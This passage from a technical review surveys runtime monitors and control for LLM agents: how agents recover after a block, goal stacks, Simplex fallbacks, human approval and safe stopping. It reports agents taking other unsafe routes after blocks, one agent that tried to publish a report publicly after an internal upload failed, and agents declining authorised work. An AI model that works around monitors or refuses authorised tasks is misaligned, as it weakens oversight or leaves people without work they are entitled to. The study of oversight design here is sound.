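| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

The check intercepted up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one case. The designs with a check used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline, which is the "tax" in the title. Some of this increase came from the planning step rather than the check.

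In every row of Dantas and colleagues' table, the safe success rate was at least as high with a check as without one. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, it rose from 0.7% to about 5%. GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule in every successful baseline run, so its safe success rate was already zero and could not fall. The table therefore does not support their summary that "enforcement reduces" the safe success rate.

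### Why so few runs were safe and successful

According to Dantas and colleagues, agents found other unsafe routes after the monitor blocked a direct violation. The original study, by Sah and colleagues, gives only weak support for this. The most common violation was using made-up customer details, which occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. But their example comes from the baseline, which had no monitor to get around. The monitor was also instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer, which probably let many made-up details through.

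Sah and colleagues themselves emphasize stalling more. They report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and looped or made no progress until it ran out of turns. In their summary, the recovery rate is at most 21%, for GPT-OSS-20B on the simpler tasks, and close to zero on complex retail tasks, but some of their detailed figures are higher.

These rates are hard to interpret because the models rarely completed the tasks. In the two designs with a check, 21.3% of runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded. The success rate was 18.7% with rejections alone, 13.1% with tool errors alone, and 7.7% with both. Rejections alone were therefore associated with a fairly small drop in success.

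The rule of accepting the last proposal after three rejections also had little effect. Only 28 runs reached that limit, and one succeeded. The check had given the same reason all three times, so a higher limit would probably not have helped. An owner should still not copy this rule, because it lets the agent carry out the action that the monitor has just rejected three times.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that an agent might stall because refusals may be rare in the data that trained the model. A block would then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes mistakes that lead to still less familiar ones. They present this as an untested hypothesis. They also found no independent replication of the study and give its main result their lowest certainty rating.

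### Results with other models and monitors

Later experiments are more encouraging. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used an LLM to turn written policies into fixed rules, then tested them on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the rules raised the safe success rate from 32.4% to 47.6% on airline tasks and from 41.0% to 47.8% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, a forbidden change usually makes the final result wrong anyway, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to get the task right.

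The retail gain depends on how one interprets the policy. If the policy lets a customer approve several changes announced together with a single "yes", the safe success rate was already 47.1% without the rules.

Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, improved the most, with its success rate on airline tasks rising from 18.4% to 46.8%. But with the rules in place it made only 28 changes to the database in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successes were runs in which it changed nothing. The rules helped mainly by stopping it from acting when it should have refused.

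*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters on the same benchmark. Its monitor checks each call against formal rules, and the paper proves that the monitor's decisions match the meaning of those rules. When the monitor explained its denials, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without a monitor, a difference that could be due to chance.

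*RAIL Guard* (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reports that agents revised their plans after safety feedback in 31 cases and did not switch to another unsafe call in any of them. With so few cases, the true rate of such switches could still be as high as about 9%. None of these studies repeats the original experiment on a leading model of late 2026, but together they make it unlikely that monitored agents typically have a safe success rate below 5%.

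### Letting the agent revise its action

The simplest response to a block is to let the agent try again. This uses few resources and keeps a false alarm from ending the run. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic measured for its coding agent, a run with 200 such actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

When a monitor blocks an action, the agent needs the reason. In the experiments by Sankar and colleagues, agents often repeated the same call after a bare denial. When the monitor named the broken rule and gave a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents also went on to meet the missing requirement and correctly carry out 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Some denied actions should never go ahead, so a low percentage is not necessarily bad.

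Sankar and colleagues sort denied calls into five kinds. These suggest different responses, shown here for the refund agent:

| Reason for the block | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The call is invalid | The account number is missing | Correct the call |
| An earlier step is missing | No status check before a bank transfer | Do that step, then try again |
| Authority is missing | The customer has not accepted store credit | Ask the person who can give it |
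| The current state rules it out | The customer already has the refund | Return to the parent goal |
| The policy forbids it | The item was on sale | Stop and explain |

Ordinary code can sometimes correct a denied call without the model. In 252 of the recorded denials, the problem was a wrong value in the call. A search program found a replacement for 88 of them, usually within a few milliseconds, and proved that the policy allowed each one. Most of these replacements sent a refund to the original payment method. The program ran only on recorded denials, so it is unclear how much it would help a working agent.

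Revision works only if the rules leave the agent a permitted way to proceed. In one of the policies that Yu and colleagues translated, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two tools for authenticating users, so no agent could have recovered. Without automatic checks for such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules would not have worked.

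A rule can pass those checks and still be too strict, so Yu and colleagues replay each rule on runs recorded before the monitor existed. One rule for a telephone company would have refused 47 of the 49 calls to a payment tool that agents made in successful runs.

The agent also needs a way to give up. The message in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent revise the action or, if no revision could make it safe, call no tool. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) allows a sales agent one revision of a rejected offer. If the monitor rejects the revision too, the agent takes no action in that round. In 42 of 50 negotiations, the agent carried out a corrected action and reached a valid agreement.

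### Returning to an earlier goal

Sometimes the action is fine and the plan behind it is wrong. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, describe a method for deciding how far back an agent should go. The harness keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current subgoal on top, and works as follows:

1. When a subgoal becomes current, after a failure, or after an important change, the LLM checks whether the subgoal still serves the whole task and whether the agent can pursue it now.
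2. If the subgoal is complete, the harness removes it. If it no longer serves the task, the harness returns to the parent goal. If a prerequisite is missing, the harness puts that on top of the stack as a new subgoal.
3. Otherwise the agent acts. After one failure it may simply try again.
4. After two failures in a row, the LLM diagnoses the cause. The harness then adds a missing prerequisite, allows another retry for a temporary fault, or returns to the parent goal if the plan is unsuitable or cannot progress.

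Fixed limits keep this from going on forever. The stack holds at most six goals, and each goal has at most eight retries, four added prerequisites and three returns. The whole run can take at most 40 to 60 actions, depending on the benchmark.

In one task, an agent had to settle the cost of a shared dinner through a payment app, but it had not logged in. ReAct, which works in one long transcript, kept making unauthorised calls and failing to log in until it ran out of steps. The new method added "log in" as a subgoal after the first error and finished the task.

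The table gives success rates on the 417 harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps. The middle columns show the rates after Liu and colleagues removed one part of the method.

| Model | ReAct | Without the readiness check | Without the diagnosis | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 29.5% | 26.6% | 31.7% |
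| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 52.5% | 51.6% | 60.0% |

The smallest model improved a great deal, but GPT-4o solved only about six more tasks, which could be due to chance. For the two larger models, a goal stack with only one of the two parts was worse than no stack, so adding explicit goals may not always help. With the smallest model, the full method used twice as many tokens per task as ReAct, but fewer per solved task.

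Returning to a parent goal changes only the agent's plan. As Liu and colleagues stress, completed actions stay in place.

They also tested the method on ordinary errors, not on a monitor's refusals. "Log in" is a sensible prerequisite for an agent with a valid account, but if a monitor has refused access, the same reasoning could make "get access" the next subgoal. The harness should therefore label refusals as refusals and let the agent add only prerequisites that the policy allows it to pursue.

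### Handing over to a simpler controller

If the agent cannot be trusted to find a safe alternative, a simpler program can take over. Lui Sha described this approach, called the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks the system's state and switches control to a simple, verified backup before the system becomes unsafe. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex main flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the simpler, long-proven control laws of the Boeing 747.

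The hard part is choosing when to switch to the backup. A state is recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system safe. The complex controller may continue only if every state it could reach by the monitor's next check is recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state then stays in one, because at each check either the next state is certain to be recoverable or the backup takes over while the current state is still recoverable.

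For a robot driving towards a wall, this becomes a formula. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, a the greatest acceleration, b the braking deceleration, and T the time between checks. In the worst case, the robot accelerates until the next check. It then has travelled `vT + aT²/2`, has a speed of `v + aT`, and needs `(v + aT)² / 2b` to stop. The complex controller may therefore keep control only while

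`d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / 2b`.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, can accelerate by 1 metre per second squared and brake by 2, and the monitor checks it every half second. The robot could stop within 1 metre if it braked at once, but the backup has to take over 2.7 metres from the wall because the robot might accelerate until the next check. With ten checks a second, that distance falls to 1.3 metres. A slower monitor therefore leaves the complex controller less space in which to operate.

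The proof uses only one fact about the complex controller, which is how fast it can make the robot accelerate, so that controller could be an LLM. The proof has to cover only the backup, the monitor and the physical limits. Serbinowska and colleagues apply a similar idea in their contingency monitors, but they build the switch into a behaviour tree instead of changing controllers.

This approach makes the robot less capable, because the backup can stop the robot but may not be able to finish its job, and a cautious switching condition makes the backup take over often. Someone also has to work out which states are recoverable, which is feasible for a braking robot but much harder for an agent that can use any website.

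### Stopping, or asking a person

If no acceptable route remains, the agent should stop and say so. This is the safest response when nothing is half finished. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests for this by requiring the agent to report the failure or clearly mark which results are unreliable when a necessary tool keeps failing and no alternative exists. An agent that works around the failure and presents its result as complete does not pass.

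Agents can also stop unnecessarily. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. Claude Code agents declined even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the check. Declining is sensible when the instructions might be false, but it holds up authorised work if they are true, so an agent that refuses should say who can lift the refusal.

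A person can supply an approval or a fact that the agent lacks, but people pay less attention the more often an agent asks. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

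The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. But users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People seem to judge a whole plan more critically than one command among dozens, so an agent should ask only about decisions that matter.

Claude Code combines several of these responses. When the automatic check blocks an action, the model receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision.

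### A safe state halfway through a transaction

Anthropic explains that Claude Code ends the process after those limits if nobody is available to answer. This usually does little harm when the agent is editing files under version control, but when it is moving money or changing a booking, stopping partway can itself cause harm.

Suppose a customer wants to move from a morning flight to an evening one. The agent cancels the morning seat and tries to book the evening one, but the monitor blocks the booking because it costs more than the customer agreed to pay. The block is correct but comes too late, because if the agent stops now, the customer has no flight, and someone else may already have bought the morning seat.

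Applying the condition from Simplex would have caught the problem one step earlier. Before each action, the harness can check whether a simple backup program could handle every possible result. The cancellation fails this check because the backup cannot guarantee the customer a seat afterwards. The agent should first check that the customer accepts the new price, then book the evening seat, and then cancel the morning one. If it has to stop between booking and cancelling, the customer has two seats, which may cost money but leaves a way to travel.

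For the refund agent, the backup could be a short program without an LLM. It could not make new payments, only check the status of earlier ones, record what it finds and pass the case to a person. It can handle a payment that times out if the harness recorded the payment beforehand and the outcome can be checked, either through the payment service or by a person. If the outcome can't be checked either way, the agent should not start the payment.

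A software agent can therefore stop safely when three things are true. First, every request it has sent has a known result or an entry in the action record that someone will follow up. Second, every completed step is acceptable on its own, or the backup can offset it. Third, no customer or other program is waiting for a step that nobody will take.

An agent can sometimes stop before an unknown result is resolved. Sankar and colleagues' monitor puts an action with an unknown result on hold and continues to count any allowance the action used. Because the customer may have to wait, the hold needs an owner and a deadline.

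A developer can test all this by stopping the agent during each request and after each action in turn. A run limited to 30 actions has at most 60 such points. The backup should be able to take over at any of them using only the action record and the services' responses, because the agent's memory may be gone.
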